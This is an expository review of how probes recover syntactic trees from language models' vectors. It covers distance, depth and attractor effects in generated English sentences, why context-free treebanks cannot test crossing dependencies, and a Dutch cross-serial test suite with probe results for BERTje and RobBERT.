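Their two probes were the structural probe, which gives the same tree to *The cat chases the mouse* and *The mouse chases the cat*, and the polar probe, which also recovers the direction and type of each link. Mostly the same group had introduced the polar probe a year earlier in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024).

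The polar probe keeps the structural probe's matrix $B$ and its distance objective. In addition, if $s = h_i - h_j$ is the difference between the vectors of two linked words, the direction of $Bs$ should reveal the type of link. Training therefore adds a second penalty to the structural one, averaged over pairs of true links $s$ and $s'$:

$$\big(\cos(Bs, Bs') - \mathbb{1}[\text{same type}]\big)^2.$$

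The last term is 1 if both links have the same type and 0 otherwise, so the penalty is smallest when links of one type are parallel and links of different types are at right angles. To label a new link, the probe compares its direction with the average direction of each type in the training data. It then determines which word depends on which by checking whether the link points in the same direction as the best-matching average or in the opposite direction.

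At layer 16, the polar probe got the link, its direction and its type correct for 70.2% of links with BERT-large, 62.9% with Llama-2 and 60.6% with Mistral. It found undirected links about as well as the structural probe. To test the directions separately, Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two links of the same type were better aligned than two links of different types, where chance is 50%. The figure was 95% for the polar probe, 80% for the raw vectors without a probe, and 50% for a polar probe on a network with random weights. The raw vectors probably reach 80% because nouns lie near nouns and verbs near verbs, so word class alone reveals much about the type of link.

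The 2024 paper also included 100 nested sentences, such as *The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher*. In a plot of the probe's vectors, the main clause looked almost the same with and without the nested material. But such plots emphasise each word's typical position, so they can look tidy even if the trees of many individual sentences are wrong.

### How the sentences separate the cues

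The larger test set, from 2025, uses four kinds of sentence. In the table, distance is the difference between the positions of the subject and verb, and depth is the number of links from the verb to the top word of the tree.

| Construction | Example | Subject and verb | Distance | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler adverbs | *The mouse quickly and silently moves* | *mouse–moves* | 4 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrases | *The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves* | *mouse–moves* | 7 | 0 |
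| Centre embedding | *The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves* | *mouse–moves* | 9 | 0 |
| | | *cat–chases* | 5 | 2 |
| | | *fox–protects* | 1 | 4 |
| Right branching | *The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves* | *cat–believes* | 1 | 0 |
| | | *fox–expects* | 1 | 1 |
| | | *mouse–moves* | 1 | 2 |

Filler adverbs increase the distance between subject and verb without adding an attractor. With a single prepositional phrase, as in *The mouse by the cat moves*, the distance is also 4, but a second noun, the attractor, is next to the verb. Right branching increases depth while every subject stays next to its verb. In centre embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another, the deepest subject and verb are the closest together.

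The sentences had one to three levels of nesting, and people already find three levels hard to understand. Diego-Simón and colleagues drew the words at random from a shared vocabulary, which produced sentences like *some neighbours by some boys rest*. They also made ungrammatical copies, in which the main verb does not agree with its subject.

### Distance and depth

In the sentences with adverbs, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a large loss for sentences with only one noun and one verb, where the probe cannot have confused the subject with another noun. More likely, it attached *mouse* and *moves* to the adverbs next to them. If the adverbs then connect the two words, a direct link would create a cycle, which a spanning tree cannot contain.

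Some of the loss may come from the oddness of the sentences, since English speakers rarely put a string of adverbs before a verb. But Vigneaux and colleagues found that accuracy also fell with distance in the Penn Treebank's own sentences for all five of their models. The decline was steep over the first few words and then nearly flat. Among individual types of link, the curve was smooth for negation and auxiliary verbs but not for the links between a verb and a clause that serves as its object.

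The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that learning the types of links makes a probe rely less on surface cues, but they did not test this.

Comparing the innermost subject and verb across sentences with increasing levels of centre embedding isolates the effect of depth, because these two words are always adjacent. Accuracy still dropped with depth, about as much as it had with distance. Within a single sentence, however, distance outweighs depth: the innermost pair scored best even though it was the deepest, because the words in the outer pairs are so far apart. The high score on innermost pairs does not show much about syntax, since the raw vectors did just as well on them.

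Comparing sentences does not perfectly isolate depth, because each new level also adds a noun and a verb and makes the sentence stranger. In right-branching sentences, accuracy fell with depth but recovered in the last clause. Diego-Simón and colleagues compare this to people's better memory for the first and last items of a list. Sentence structure may be a simpler explanation, because the last verb has no further clause depending on it, so fewer nearby words are candidates for a link.

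### Attractors

A single prepositional phrase was enough to cause errors in the polar probe, which tended to link the verb to both the subject and the attractor. The probe made more wrong predictions than correct ones.

As with *The dog near the cats barks*, such an error lowers UUAS only slightly. In *The mouse by the cat moves*, a probe that links *moves* to both nouns misses only the link between *mouse* and *cat*, which this treebank's scheme joins directly. The link between subject and verb still counts as recovered, although the probe's tree gives the verb two candidate subjects. In practice, UUAS fell somewhat further because the probe often misplaced the preposition as well.

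BERT-large made this error less often. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses the words on both sides of each word, which seems plausible. Mistral and Llama-2 compute the vector for *mouse* before processing the words that follow it, so only the vector for *moves* can reflect the link between the two words.

The probe did worse when the attractor had the same number as the subject, as in *The mouse by the cat moves*, than when it did not, as in *The mouse by the cats moves*. People usually show the opposite pattern, and are more willing to accept *The key to the cabinets were rusty* than the same sentence with *cabinet*. The tasks differ, though, because people are judging the verb's form, and a noun with a different number suggests the wrong form, while the probe has to identify the verb's subject, and a noun with the same number is a more plausible candidate.

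The effect of number shows that the probe uses more than distance, but not that it uses structure, because a rule that links each verb to the nearest noun that agrees with it would produce the same pattern. This rule finds *mouse* when the attractor is *cats* but fails when it is *cat*. Finding the subject requires structure only in the second case, where the probe did worse. Wrong verb forms also increased its errors, as expected if it relied on agreement.

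### What the probes still do better

Both probes recovered syntactic links more accurately than the raw vectors did, except for the innermost pairs in centre-embedded sentences and very deep links in the treebank (around depth 10). The raw vectors contain the same information, so the trained matrix must be extracting something useful from them.

The probes also did far better than a baseline that uses only the distance between word positions, plus a little random noise. That baseline is easy to beat because it mostly links neighbouring words and so misses almost every distant subject. A harder baseline would link each verb to the nearest noun before it. This rule would be right on every sentence with only filler adverbs, every right-branching clause and every innermost pair, and wrong on every sentence with a prepositional phrase. The probes do not behave like this rule either, since they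 lose accuracy on the adverb sentences and link some verbs to their true subjects across a prepositional phrase.

### Predictable words and nonsense words

Diego-Simón and colleagues also asked whether probes find a link more easily when its words are predictable. They measured each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding words. In the treebank, surprisal made almost no difference. In generated sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly with the surprisal of the verb and fell slightly with that of the subject. They also trained a classifier on distance, depth and surprisal to predict which links the polar probe would find, and it relied mostly on distance and depth.

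This result is compatible with the 15-point loss that Maudslay and Cotterell found with pseudowords, because a surprising word is very different from a made-up one. *Mouse* can be unexpected in a sentence and still have a vector like those the probe learned from. A pseudoword has no such vector, and the model had no training data showing which words it goes with. The pseudoword test also replaced many words at once, which removed clues that remain when only one word is surprising. The generated sentences had little meaning to lose, because random words rarely indicate which noun goes with which verb.

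The result for ungrammatical verbs suggests that some kinds of surprisal do affect a probe's accuracy. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested 11 language models on sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject. The average surprisal of the verb was 5.5 bits when it was grammatical and 11.3 when it was not. So the verbs in the ungrammatical copies are very likely much more surprising, and the probe did make more errors on those copies. Perhaps unpredictability makes a probe less accurate only when it comes with the loss of a grammatical clue, such as agreement. One could test this by running the same probe on three versions of each sentence that differ in a single word: an expected word, an unexpected word of the same class, or a pseudoword.

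Diego-Simón and colleagues conclude that their probes respond more to structural properties of language than to statistical ones. They count distance as structural here, though they call it superficial in their abstract. A preference for linking neighbouring words is a statistical regularity of the training data, so the result does not show that the probes detect syntax independent of such regularities.

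### Where the errors come from

Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations for the errors. Most links in the probes' training data join adjacent words, which may bias the matrix towards short links. The structural penalty covers all pairs of words, but including distant pairs probably strengthens the bias, because words far apart in an ordinary sentence are usually far apart in the tree as well, and a matrix that places them far apart is usually right. Kunz and Kuhlmann reported that probes trained on short arcs failed to label long ones, which fits this explanation.

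One way to test whether the vectors link verbs to distant subjects is to train a probe on controlled sentences with many such subjects. The training and test sentences would need different constructions, because a probe trained on prepositional phrases could just learn to link the last verb to the first noun. If training on centre embedding improved accuracy on prepositional phrases, the vectors must already have contained the links.

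Another possibility is that the models encode syntax in a form that no linear map can read. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the probe's squared distance with

$$d(h_i, h_j)^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which has the same number of trained parameters. With multilingual BERT, UUAS rose from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and improved in all five other languages too. Two other non-linear formulas did not help consistently, so the gain depends on this particular one. White and colleagues note its similarity to the formula for attention.

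This squared distance can never exceed 2, so the probe cannot match large tree distances and mainly fits words that are close in the tree. That might help with subjects that are far from their verbs in the sentence, since they are only one link away in the tree. But the scores combine links of all lengths, so they do not show whether accuracy on the long ones improved. Running this probe on the controlled sentences would test that directly.

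The models themselves may also fail to represent some of the links. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) found that models were almost perfect at choosing verb forms in short nested sentences, but worse than chance when a prepositional phrase separated the inner subject from its verb. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a test in which a more recent large model outperformed people on almost all nested structures after seeing two or eight example sentences.

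A gap in what the model has learned is an unlikely explanation for sentences with a single prepositional phrase. Von der Malsburg and Padó found that, for singular subjects, a plural attractor reduced the penalty for a wrong verb form from about 7.2 bits to 4.9, which still left the right form about 30 times as probable as the wrong one. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) tested two Qwen models on similar sentences with up to three attractors. Accuracy fell with each added attractor but stayed above chance, even for new nouns whose grammatical number the models had learned only from pictures.

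However, choosing the right verb form does not prove that a model has found the subject. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that models do much worse on some difficult agreement sentences than on others, which may mean that they use specific patterns instead of one general rule. These studies also tested different models from those that Diego-Simón and colleagues probed. Recording both the model's choice of verb form and the probe's tree for the same sentence would be more informative. If the probe failed mainly on sentences where the model also chose the wrong form, it would be more likely that the model had not learned the structure. If the probe failed just as often where the model chose the right form, the problem would more likely be in the probe.

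Changing the vectors while keeping the probe fixed would also help separate the two. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest putting a carefully designed prompt before each test sentence. If an already trained probe did better with the prompt, the improvement would have to come from the model's vectors. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* used a similar approach on questions like *What did she think he ate?* The researchers replaced the model's activations for the main verb with those for another verb, such as *see*, and left the words of the question unchanged. In 8 of 13 models, the probe's distance between *what* and the embedded subject and its distance between that subject and its verb shifted in opposite directions. Because the probe stayed the same, these shifts reflect a change in the vectors. In the sentences with attractors, one could likewise replace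 the activations for *cat* with those for *cats* and see whether the verb's link moves.

This benchmark contains only context-free sentences, so even finding every subject would not show that a probe can recover crossing dependencies. In the centre-embedded example, the arc from *fox* to *protects* lies inside the arc from *cat* to *chases*, which lies inside the arc from *mouse* to *moves*. In the other constructions, the arcs are also nested or side by side, so they never cross.

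## Why a context-free treebank leaves rival explanations standing

A context-free grammar is a list of rules, each of which replaces a single symbol with a sequence of words and other symbols. Five rules are enough for centre embedding:

- S → NP V
- NP → *the* N
- NP → *the* N *that* NP V
- N → *mouse*, *cat* or *fox*
- V → *moves*, *chases* or *protects*

S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, N for a noun and V for a verb. A derivation starts with S and replaces symbols until only words remain. S becomes NP V, then *the* N *that* NP V V, then *the* N *that the* N V V, and finally *the mouse that the cat chases moves*. The rule that replaces NP with *the* N *that* NP V introduces another NP, so it can apply again inside its own result, without limit. Applying it twice gives *the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves*. The grammar is called "context-free" because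 a rule for NP applies wherever an NP stands, whatever is next to it.

A context-free grammar puts each replacement exactly where the old symbol stood, so the words that come from one NP stay together. Van Cranenburgh and Bod, in *Discontinuous Parsing with an Efficient and Accurate DOP Model*, treat context-free grammars as the simplest case of a larger family, in which a phrase may consist of several separate stretches of words. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds generated their Dutch test sentences with one of these richer grammars, a multiple context-free grammar.

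To turn phrases into dependencies, one picks a head word for each phrase and links it to the heads of the smaller phrases inside. Only the head of a phrase then has a link to anything outside it. This rules out crossing links, though links can still nest. Suppose words 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand in that order, with links 1–3 and 2–4. The smallest phrase containing 2 and 4 is unbroken, so it also contains 3. Its head is 2 or 4, because the link between them joins the phrase's head to the head of one of its parts. Since word 3 is not the head, its link to word 1 must stay inside the phrase, which therefore contains all four words. By the same reasoning, the smallest phrase containing 1 and 3 also contains all four words and has 1 or 3 as its head. The two phrases are therefore the same phrase, which is impossible because a phrase has only one head.

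### Traces in the Penn Treebank

Ordinary English contains phrases that are interrupted by other words. *PLCFRS Parsing of English Discontinuous Constituents* (Evang and Kallmeyer, 2011) gives an example from the Penn Treebank, *Areas of the factory were particularly dusty where the crocidolite was used*. The last five words belong with *Areas of the factory*, but *were particularly dusty* comes between them.

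In such cases, the treebank's annotators attached the displaced phrase where the tree stays unbroken. They put a trace, a marker that corresponds to no word, where the phrase would normally belong, and gave the two the same number. In *What should I do?*, a trace after *do* shows that *what* is the object of *do*. The full annotation thus records links that the tree alone does not.

Researchers usually delete the traces and numbers before they train a parser. Evang and Kallmeyer explain that a parser would have to consider far too many places where a trace could go, and that a context-free grammar cannot match the numbers.

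Kogkalidis and Wijnholds cite *Parsing with Treebank Grammars*, Klein and Manning's 2001 paper about parsing speed, for their claim that the Penn Treebank is context-free. Klein and Manning read a grammar directly off the *Wall Street Journal* trees by turning each node and its immediate parts into a rule. They always removed the shared numbers that connect each trace to its phrase first. Their standard version kept the unconnected traces as rules that produce no words, and other versions removed these too.

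Klein and Manning's grammar is context-free because of how they extracted it, so they did not test whether the treebank is context-free. The same procedure produces a context-free grammar from any collection of trees without crossing branches, though that grammar may need many rules. Krotov and others extracted more than 17,000 from the treebank's second release.

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds are therefore right about the trees as researchers normally use them, but not about the full annotation, and still less about English. The stripped trees limit what a probe can get credit for, because a converter that works from them and picks one head per phrase produces an answer key with no crossing links. In the factory sentence, the converter cannot link *used* to *Areas*, so it will probably choose *were* or *dusty*. A probe that correctly links *used* to *Areas* is then marked wrong for that link.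 The structural probe's spanning tree may contain crossing links, but at least one link in every crossing pair counts as wrong.

A more general objection to stripped trees is that test sets made of unbroken phrases leave out sentences with displaced material or annotate them incorrectly, as van Cranenburgh, Scha and Bod (2016) point out in *Data-Oriented Parsing with Discontinuous Constituents and Function Tags*. They stress that this is the annotators' choice. Of three German treebanks, NeGra and TIGER have crossing branches, while TüBa-D/Z avoids them.

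### How often phrases break up

Evang and Kallmeyer moved displaced English phrases back to where their traces were. The treebank has 49,208 trees, and 17,187 of them had at least one phrase to move. In 7,397 of these, the move left no gap, typically because the displaced phrase was a subject like *who*, which is already next to its clause. The other 9,790 trees have at least one phrase with a gap, and nearly all of them have only one gap per phrase.

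The figures for German cover both phrases and dependencies. Maier and Lichte, in *Characterizing Discontinuity in Constituent Treebanks*, converted NeGra and TIGER to dependency trees and counted the non-projective ones. A tree is non-projective if some word and all its direct and indirect dependents do not form an unbroken stretch of the sentence. Such a tree has crossing arcs when it is drawn with an extra arc marking the top word of the sentence.

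| Treebank | Sentences with a broken phrase | Sentences with a non-projective dependency tree |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (English), traces restored | 19.9% | – |
| Penn Treebank (English), traces stripped | 0% | – |
| NeGra (German) | about 30% | 18.9% |
| TIGER (German) | about 30% | 19.8% |

In the German rows, counting dependencies instead of phrases lowers the share by about ten points, so the German figure comparable to the English 19.9% is 30%, not 19%. Dutch resembles German more than English in how common discontinuous structures are. Yang, Levy and Kim (2022), in *Unsupervised Discontinuous Constituency Parsing with Mildly Context-Sensitive Grammars*, chose German and Dutch for their experiments because these structures are more common there than in English.

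The share of sentences that would help test a probe for subjects is smaller than these percentages. Maier and Lichte's example, *Darüber muß nachgedacht werden* ("that must be thought about"), has two broken phrases but no subject, and *What should I do?* has only one subject. A sentence can be used to test how a probe matches verbs to subjects across crossing links only if it has at least two verbs whose subject links cross, and most displaced phrases do not create such a crossing.

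### Three ways to find a subject

The sentence *the teacher sees the student help the duck swim* has three verbs, each with its own subject. A probe might find the subjects by any of these rules, none of which involves grammatical structure:

- Nearest noun: each verb takes the closest noun before it.
- Nested pairing: going from left to right, each verb takes the closest noun before it that no earlier verb has taken.
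- Crossed pairing: the first verb takes the first noun, the second verb takes the second noun, and so on.

All three rules find *teacher* as the subject for *sees*, *student* for *help* and *duck* for *swim*. A perfect score on sentences like this one is equally good evidence for each rule and for real knowledge of subjects.

A Dutch subordinate clause with the same meaning is *dat de docent de student de eend ziet helpen zwemmen*, word for word "that the teacher the student the duck sees help swim". All the nouns come first, followed by their verbs in the same order, so every subject arc crosses the other two. Linguists call this pattern cross-serial dependencies.

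| Verb | True subject | Nearest noun | Nested pairing | Crossed pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ziet* (sees) | *docent* | *eend* | *eend* | *docent* |
| *helpen* (help) | *student* | *eend* | *student* | *student* |
| *zwemmen* (swim) | *eend* | *eend* | *docent* | *eend* |

The nearest-noun rule matches only the last verb with its correct subject, and nested pairing matches only the middle one. Crossed pairing matches all three correctly, so this Dutch clause can distinguish between explanations that its English translation cannot.

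### What crossing adds to the test

A test set can be useful without going beyond context-free sentences. The centre-embedded sentences that Diego-Simón and colleagues gave their English probes are context-free, and the nearest-noun rule fails on them. The next table gives the number of correct subjects for four constructions.

| Sentence | Subject arcs | Nearest noun | Nested pairing | Crossed pairing |
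|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the teacher sees the student help the duck swim* | side by side | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| *the mouse by the cat moves* | only one | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| *the mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves* | nested | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| *de docent de student de eend ziet helpen zwemmen* | crossing | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A treebank can separate rival rules only on the test items where they give different answers. If two rules disagree on only 3% of the verbs, their accuracy can differ by at most three percentage points, whether or not the trees are context-free. Ordinary text has few of the sentences that would separate the rules best, such as those with deep centre embedding. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues cite a corpus study that found centre embedding at most three levels deep in writing and two in speech.

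Centre-embedded sentences even distinguish nested from crossed pairing, but nested pairing gives the right answer on them. Dutch sentences with crossing dependencies can show where it fails. The nested-pairing rule as stated here also fails on a simple prepositional phrase, because in *the mouse by the cat moves* it picks *cat*, but this is easy to fix by skipping nouns that follow a preposition. One could keep patching the rule for each troublesome English construction until it might be right about every sentence of a context-free test set, yet it would still be unable to produce links that cross. Any rule of this kind fails on a sentence with crossing dependencies, however well it has been patched.

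A context-free treebank with enough of the right sentences can rule out many shortcuts, but because its links never cross, it cannot rule out the possibility that a probe, or the model it is applied to, handles only nested links. This limitation may hardly matter for a claim about English subjects, since English subject links seldom cross others, but it matters a great deal for a claim that language models have learned syntactic dependencies in general.

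Some evidence suggests that neural networks can have trouble with crossing in particular. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*, trained small language models with a built-in stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. A stack suits nested pairing because the most recent noun is always on top. The training sentences, from 32 artificial languages, had at most eight words and included the simplest crossing pattern, with three nouns and two verbs. The models struggled to generalise to more complicated crossing sentences, although models with more limited memory did better. BERT has no such stack, so the result is little evidence about BERT itself, but it makes a preference for nesting a realistic rival explanation in at least some networks.

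Crossing sentences also have a weakness. Crossed pairing gets every subject right in the Dutch example just by counting nouns and verbs, with no knowledge of subjects. A probe that did well on such clauses alone might be using each word's position among the nouns or verbs. Adding centre-embedded sentences to the test would expose this, because crossed pairing gets two of three subjects wrong there. No single pairing rule in the table works for all four constructions.

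Restoring the crossing branches in an ordinary treebank is not enough either. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues built two parsers for treebanks with crossing branches. One used a grammar that allows broken phrases directly. The other was context-free and split each broken phrase into specially labelled pieces, which were rejoined afterwards. In *Wake your friend up*, for example, *wake* and *up* became separate pieces. Both parsers also used tree fragments that recurred in the training data. The table shows F1 for labelled phrases on test sentences of up to 40 words.

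| Treebank | Broken phrases allowed | Context-free with special labels |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (English), traces restored | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| TIGER (German) | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| Lassy (Dutch) | 76.6 | 76.2 |

The context-free parser did practically as well in all three languages. Most phrases in these treebanks are unbroken, so the scores are not very sensitive to the difference between the grammars. Still, van Cranenburgh and colleagues conclude that stored fragments can replace the more powerful grammar, though they note that their approach reproduces displaced links reliably only to the extent that the training data contains them. During development, they accidentally assigned the fragments' frequencies to the wrong fragments, and the F1 score on German fell only from 77.7 to 74.1. A grammar without the larger fragments scored 65.9. They took this to suggest that most of the gain came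 from memorising larger chunks of trees.

That is simple pattern extraction without a language model, and it handles crossing branches if they are familiar. To rule it out, a test needs crossing patterns that are longer than those in the training text or that combine in new ways.

### Is natural language context-free?

Linguists have argued since the 1950s about whether context-free grammars can describe human languages. A language is weakly context-free if some context-free grammar generates exactly its grammatical word strings, regardless of the structures it assigns them. It is strongly context-free if such a grammar also assigns the strings their correct structures.

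A context-free grammar can generate correct Dutch sentences while giving them the wrong structure. Take a grammar with two rules for the clause, X → NP X V and X → NP V. It puts a verb at the end for every noun phrase at the beginning, so with suitable words it generates *de docent de student de eend ziet helpen zwemmen*. But it introduces *eend* together with *ziet*, and *docent* together with *zwemmen*, which are the mistakes of nested pairing. The error is not visible in the word string, because the form of a Dutch noun phrase like *de student* does not depend on which verb it goes with. Only the finite verb *ziet* has to agree with its subject, and the grammar can enforce this with separate symbols for singular and plural clauses.

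In *Natural Languages and Context-Free Languages*, Pullum and Gazdar (1982) rejected the existing arguments that some languages were not weakly context-free, including the one from Dutch. In the same year, Bresnan, Kaplan, Peters and Zaenen argued in *Cross-Serial Dependencies in Dutch* that no context-free grammar could assign the Dutch clauses their correct structures. Both can be right, because whether a language is weakly context-free depends only on its word strings, not on the structures assigned to them.

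Huybregts (1984), in *The Weak Inadequacy of Context-Free Phrase Structure Grammars*, and Shieber (1985), in *Evidence against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, settled the weak version using Swiss German clauses with the same crossing order as in Dutch. El-Naggar and colleagues render one in English words as *We Hans the house helped paint*. In Swiss German, the verb for *help* requires a dative object and the verb for *paint* an accusative one, so *Hans* must be dative and *the house* accusative. Changing either case makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the crossing links affect which strings of words are grammatical.

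Shieber turned this into a proof. He picked out the clauses in which a series of accusative nouns comes before a series of dative nouns, and a series of verbs meaning *let* before a series meaning *help*. Each *let* needs its own accusative and each *help* its own dative, so apart from a few fixed words, the clauses have the form

$$a^m\, b^n\, c^m\, d^n,$$

where $a$ is an accusative noun, $b$ a dative noun, $c$ the verb *let* and $d$ the verb *help*, and the exponents say how many of each there are. If a language is context-free, the strings in it that fit a simple fixed template like "some $a$s, then some $b$s, then some $c$s, then some $d$s" also form a context-free language. But no context-free grammar generates exactly the strings above. It could match the $b$s with the $c$s and the $a$s with the $d$s, since those pairs nest. In Swiss German, the $a$s have to match the $c$s across all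 the $b$s, while the $b$s match the $d$s. So Swiss German cannot be context-free.

The proof assumes that the series can be any length. Nobody produces clauses with ten nouns followed by ten verbs, and if three were the maximum, a context-free grammar could list every permitted combination. Many linguists still accept the conclusion and look for grammars only slightly more powerful than context-free ones, which they call mildly context-sensitive. El-Naggar and colleagues describe cross-serial dependencies as the upper limit of the syntactic complexity found in human languages.

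The Dutch evidence is enough for probing, even though it is the weaker result for linguistics. A probe's score depends on the links it recovers, and nested pairing already gets two of three links wrong in a clause short enough for people to understand. A language model that matched Swiss German nouns and verbs wrongly would make case errors, so training would push it towards the right pairs. In Dutch, however, the wrong pairs mostly predict the same word forms, and the model has to rely on meaning, such as the fact that ducks swim. A failure on Dutch may therefore reflect weak training pressure towards the correct links, as well as any difficulty with crossing.

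## A Dutch test suite with crossing dependencies

Dutch verb clusters with more than two verbs are very rare in ordinary text. In *Revisiting processing complexity of nested and cross-serial dependencies*, Yadav, Frank and colleagues (2025) searched 252.8 million Dutch web sentences for the exact verb sequences in their experiments, such as *zien lopen* ("see run") and *helpen zien lopen* ("help see run"). The two-verb sequences occurred 13,077 times and the three-verb sequences only three times.

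Testing a probe on many such clauses therefore requires generating them. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds wrote one grammar for verb raising, the construction in *dat de docent de student de eend ziet helpen zwemmen*, and another for control verbs such as *promise*. With a small lexicon, the grammars generate many Dutch sentences and mark each verb's subject.

### Rules that build two strings at once

In a context-free grammar, every symbol stands for one unbroken string of words. A multiple context-free grammar also allows a symbol to stand for a tuple, a fixed number of strings that stay separate until a later rule places each one. Describing verb raising requires pairs, with the nouns in one string and the verbs in the other.

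Kogkalidis and Wijnholds used four rules for verb raising. A simplified set of three, written here for illustration, is enough for the clause about the duck:

$$\textbf{Base:}\quad \mathrm{INF}(x,\; y) \leftarrow \mathrm{NP}(x),\ \mathrm{V}(y)$$

$$\textbf{Embed:}\quad \mathrm{INF}(x\,z,\; y\,w) \leftarrow \mathrm{NP}(x),\ \mathrm{R}(y),\ \mathrm{INF}(z, w)$$

$$\textbf{Close:}\quad \mathrm{CLAUSE}(\textit{dat}\; x\,z\,y\,w) \leftarrow \mathrm{NP}(x),\ \mathrm{F}(y),\ \mathrm{INF}(z, w)$$

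The right side of each rule lists the parts, and the left side shows how to arrange their strings. INF is the pair, NP is a noun phrase, V is a plain infinitive like *zwemmen*, R is an infinitive like *helpen* that takes another verb, and F is a finite verb like *ziet*.

| Rule | Noun string | Verb string |
|---|---|---|
| Base | *de eend* | *zwemmen* |
| Embed | *de student de eend* | *helpen zwemmen* |
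| Close | *de docent de student de eend* | *ziet helpen zwemmen* |

The Close rule also joins the two strings and puts *dat* in front. Before that, Embed can apply any number of times, each time adding one noun to the front of one string and one verb to the front of the other.

Every rule introduces a verb together with its subject, so generating a sentence also gives the correct subject for each verb. One step introduces *eend* and *zwemmen*, and another introduces *student* and *helpen*, although other words separate each pair in the finished sentence.

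The rules produce German word order if Embed and Close put the new verb after the old ones ($w\,y$ instead of $y\,w$), as in *dat de docent de student de eend zwemmen helpen ziet*, which has Dutch words but nested links. The noun string and the verb string of each INF are then always side by side, so a single string could replace them, and the grammar is context-free again.

### Control verbs and verb raising

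In verb raising, the structure alone determines who does what. If *hoort* ("hears") replaces *ziet* in the example, the teacher hears, the student still helps, and the duck still swims.

With control verbs, the subject of the infinitive also depends on the verb that comes before it. In *The teacher promised the student to leave*, the teacher will leave, but in *The teacher forced the student to leave*, the student will. The two sentences have the same word order and word classes, so finding the subject of *leave* requires knowing that *promise* is a subject-control verb and *force* is an object-control verb. Dutch *beloven* and *dwingen* differ in the same way.

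Control verbs can also embed one another. The table uses English for readability.

| Sentence | Subject of the middle verb | Subject of *leave* |
|---|---|---|
| *The teacher asks the student to force the doctor to leave* | *student* | *doctor* |
| *The teacher promises the student to force the doctor to leave* | *teacher* | *doctor* |
| *The teacher asks the student to promise the doctor to leave* | *student* | *student* |
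| *The teacher promises the student to promise the doctor to leave* | *teacher* | *teacher* |

All four sentences have the same order of nouns and verbs, so no rule based on that order gets them all right. Control sentences therefore protect against positional shortcuts better than raising sentences, which a probe can solve by counting, using crossed pairing to match nouns and verbs in order. But a probe can fail on control sentences because the model has not learned that *promise* is unusual in this respect. That failure would reflect a gap in the model's knowledge of words and would be weak evidence about crossing.

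### The probe and its training

For each verb, the probe has to pick its subject from the noun phrases in the sentence. It gives every noun phrase $n$ a score $s(v, n)$ for the verb $v$, computed from the language model's vectors, and turns the scores into shares that add up to one, as attention does inside a language model:

$$p(n \mid v) = \frac{\exp s(v,n)}{\sum_{n'} \exp s(v,n')}.$$

The probe selects the noun phrase with the largest share separately for each verb, so it can select the same noun phrase for several verbs. Control sentences require this. In the last row of the table, for example, the teacher is the subject of all three verbs. But in a raising cluster, where every verb has its own subject, it also allows the probe to incorrectly assign one noun phrase to the whole cluster.

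Accuracy on this task is a much more direct measure than UUAS of whether the probe finds subjects, because it excludes easy links such as those to *the*.

Kogkalidis and Wijnholds probed two Dutch models, BERTje (2019), which follows BERT, and RobBERT (2020), which follows RoBERTa. Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues later tested both models in *BLiMP-NL* (2025) and listed 109 million parameters for BERTje and 117 million for RobBERT, so both are about the size of BERT-base.

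The probe was trained only on 10,000 natural sentences from Lassy, a treebank of written Dutch. If it had been trained on generated raising clauses, it could have learned crossed pairing from them, and a high score would have shown only that the vectors encode the order of the nouns and verbs. It had little opportunity to learn this rule from Lassy, because ordinary text contains so few long clusters. If it still found the subjects in the generated clauses, the most natural explanation would be that the model marks subjects the same way in both kinds of sentence.

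### The scores

| Model | Lassy (%) | Control (%) | Verb raising (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTje | 97.6 | 48.0 | 43.1 |
| RobBERT | 92.5 | 40.6 | 29.2 |

Using BERTje's vectors, the probe found nearly every subject in natural text but fewer than half of those in the generated sentences. Kogkalidis and Wijnholds concluded that neither model had learned the dependencies they tested.

The averages don't show how steeply accuracy fell as the generated structures became more deeply nested. With BERTje, accuracy on raising fell from 92.2% at depth 2 to 23% at depth 6. The probe thus did almost as well on the shallowest raising sentences as on Lassy.

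A random guess among $k$ nouns is right $1/k$ of the time, which is 50% for two nouns, 33% for three, 25% for four and 17% for six. BERTje's 23% is close to chance for four nouns, and would be only slightly above chance for six. RobBERT's average of 29.2% is between chance for three nouns and chance for four.

When Kogkalidis and Wijnholds looked at the wrong answers from the probe on RobBERT, which scored near chance, they found that it tended to choose the noun nearest to the verb. In a raising clause with three verbs, this habit finds one subject in three, the same as random guessing, so only the pattern of errors distinguishes the two. In ordinary text, the nearest noun would often be right. This habit is the clearest sign of pattern extraction in these results, but interpreting it also requires knowing how many Lassy sentences a nearest-noun rule would solve by itself. If the rule reached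 90% there, RobBERT's 92.5% would be little evidence that the model had learned the structure.

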